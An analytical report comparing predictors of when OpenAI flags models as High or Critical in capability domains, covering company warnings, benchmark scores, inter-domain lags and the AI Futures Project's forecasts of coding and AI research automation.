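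It is unclear whether OpenAI later gave an explicit warning for AI self-improvement. In its 7 August announcement, 102 days before the flag, OpenAI said that models had "approached" AI self-improvement capabilities "at this level". But the remark came in a sentence about the history of its framework, which also listed biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it included no prediction. OpenAI did not mention AI self-improvement on 1 September, when it confirmed Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity.

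A better hint came two days later, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had fallen short of the indicative level for High on its debugging test. A careful reader could have guessed that the next Astra model might reach that level, and OpenAI flagged that model 75 days later. But the shortfall could have been anywhere from one bug to nine, and one score isn't enough to tell how fast models are improving. Mowshowitz wrote that the High rating was "to be expected" from the model's underlying capabilities, but only four days after OpenAI announced the rating.

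### How much a warning is worth

OpenAI gave 29 days' notice before its biology flag. A forecaster who assumed the same notice for cybersecurity and counted from the November warning would have predicted the cyber flag for 17 December 2025, 50 days too early. Counting from the December warning would have given 8 January 2026, 28 days too early. Both errors are smaller than the 82-day error from using the lag to predict the AI self-improvement flag.

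Predictions based on warnings have smaller absolute errors than those based on the lag, mainly because warnings come late, when less time remains. Their proportional errors are larger. The actual notice was 2.7 times as long as predicted in the first case and twice as long in the second, while the second lag was only 1.4 times as long as the first. OpenAI's notice periods have been less regular than its lags.

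One to three months' warning is enough for a customer or a government to review its plans, but probably not to build new defences. OpenAI had longer to prepare. When it issued the June 2025 warning, its board's safety committee had already reviewed the planned biological safeguards, and it had introduced early versions of them with models such as o3.

OpenAI also controls both the warning and the flag. Once it has told the public to expect a High model and prepared the safeguards, it can raise a precautionary flag more easily, so a warning may make a flag more likely. The warnings' good record therefore shows that OpenAI can predict its own decisions, but it is much weaker evidence of when its models crossed the thresholds.

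The 2025 warnings were also hard to prove wrong, because "upcoming" and "in the near future" have no end date. If OpenAI had given a 70% chance of a cybersecurity flag by the end of February, outsiders could score that forecast and compare it with later ones.

### Forecasts of coding and research automation

The AI Futures Project publishes regular forecasts of AI research automation. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder. This is the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. Their median dates were more than two years apart:

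| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They combined three estimates of how far away the Automated Coder is, based on the time horizon, AI company revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). They prefer uplift because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

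The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is *u*<sub>0</sub> today, the gain doubles every *D* months and an Automated Coder requires an uplift of *u*\*, the wait is

*t* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub>((*u*\* − 1) / (*u*<sub>0</sub> − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. (His overall median is earlier because it also uses a fuller model and the other methods.)

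The resulting date depends heavily on present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4. The date is May 2029 if uplift starts at 1.2 and September 2027 if it starts at 4.

In February 2026, a METR researcher published a related forecast of nearly full automation of AI research and development. METR describes it as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, so agreement between the two would not be independent confirmation.

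On 10 November 2026, a week before OpenAI's flag, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much closer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They focused on a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

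| Method in the November update | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
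| Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |

None of the methods in the August or November update uses a lag between domains. The forecasters work from evidence about programming and research, so they do not need to assume that thresholds are evenly spaced.

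Several of the six methods rely on the same data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be. The biggest influence on the new forecast was METR's investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and estimated that Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

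METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the present acceleration. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues use. With the same 80% share, METR's alternative assumptions would give a figure between 1.1 and 2.5. At 1.1, AI would hardly have sped up progress, and the main reason for the earlier dates would disappear.

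### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score the main forecasts, because neither the Automated Coder nor the Superhuman AI Researcher had arrived by the AI Futures Project's November update. Some of the group's earlier predictions can be checked. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described month by month how AI might become superhuman during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

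The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The group later raised this to about 75%, and in August put it at 70% to 90%. In November it concluded that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The August and November judgements concern different quantities, so both could be right, but within three months the group went from treating its scenario as too fast to treating it as too slow on the measure that matters most for AI research automation.

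The group's own model did not predict this. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, the weight given to a rival model that had put a 40% chance on that outcome should rise at least tenfold relative to the group's model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

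Their dates have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027. His median for the Superhuman AI Researcher then moved forward by about a year or more between August and November. Large revisions are reasonable when the evidence changes, but forecasts that change this much can't be trusted to within a few months.

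None of these forecasts gave a date for OpenAI's High rating in AI self-improvement, but the August formula can be adapted to produce one. The calculation assumes that High corresponds to a doubling of research labour, which is probably the most that one capable assistant per researcher would add. Lifland and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate that AI was already making research labour 1.7 times as productive. If the gain doubles every five months, it grows from 0.7 to 1 in 2.6 months, which gives early November 2026, compared with the actual rating on 17 November.

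That is much closer than the lag's forecast, but the comparison is unfair because the inputs were chosen after the flag. Starting from Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for coding would have put the crossing in August or earlier, and starting from 1.2 would have put it in August 2027. Forecasters could test the method properly if they agreed in advance on how much uplift each threshold requires and how to measure it.

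### The predictors side by side

The developer's warnings and test scores are better than the lag for predicting a flag within the next three months, because they show whether a threshold in that domain is close. For later flags, the options are the lag and trends in AI research ability. The trends measure something more relevant, but they have not yet produced a dated forecast of a flag.

| Predictor | Notice given | Record so far | Main weakness |
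|---|---|---|---|
| Previous lag | 203 days | One forecast, 82 days too early | Assumes evenly spaced thresholds |
| OpenAI's warnings of High | 29 days in biology; 79 and 57 days in cybersecurity | Flags followed in both domains | Mostly undated, and OpenAI controls both the warning and the flag |
| OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical | 25 days before the finding | Confirmed in its only use | Already a precautionary flag |
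| Capture-the-flag scores | 79 days | Rose sharply before the flag, but tied for the last model below High and the first one flagged | Covers one skill, with no published pass mark |
| Debugging score | 75 days | Just below the possible range for High, one model before the flag | Only 41 bugs, and no published pass mark |
| Time-horizon trend | Months to years | No dated forecast of a flag to score | No developer states its thresholds in hours |
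| AI Futures Project's forecasts | Months to years | Main events still open; gave under 4% to the speed-up it now infers | Forecasts other events, and relies heavily on data from one company |
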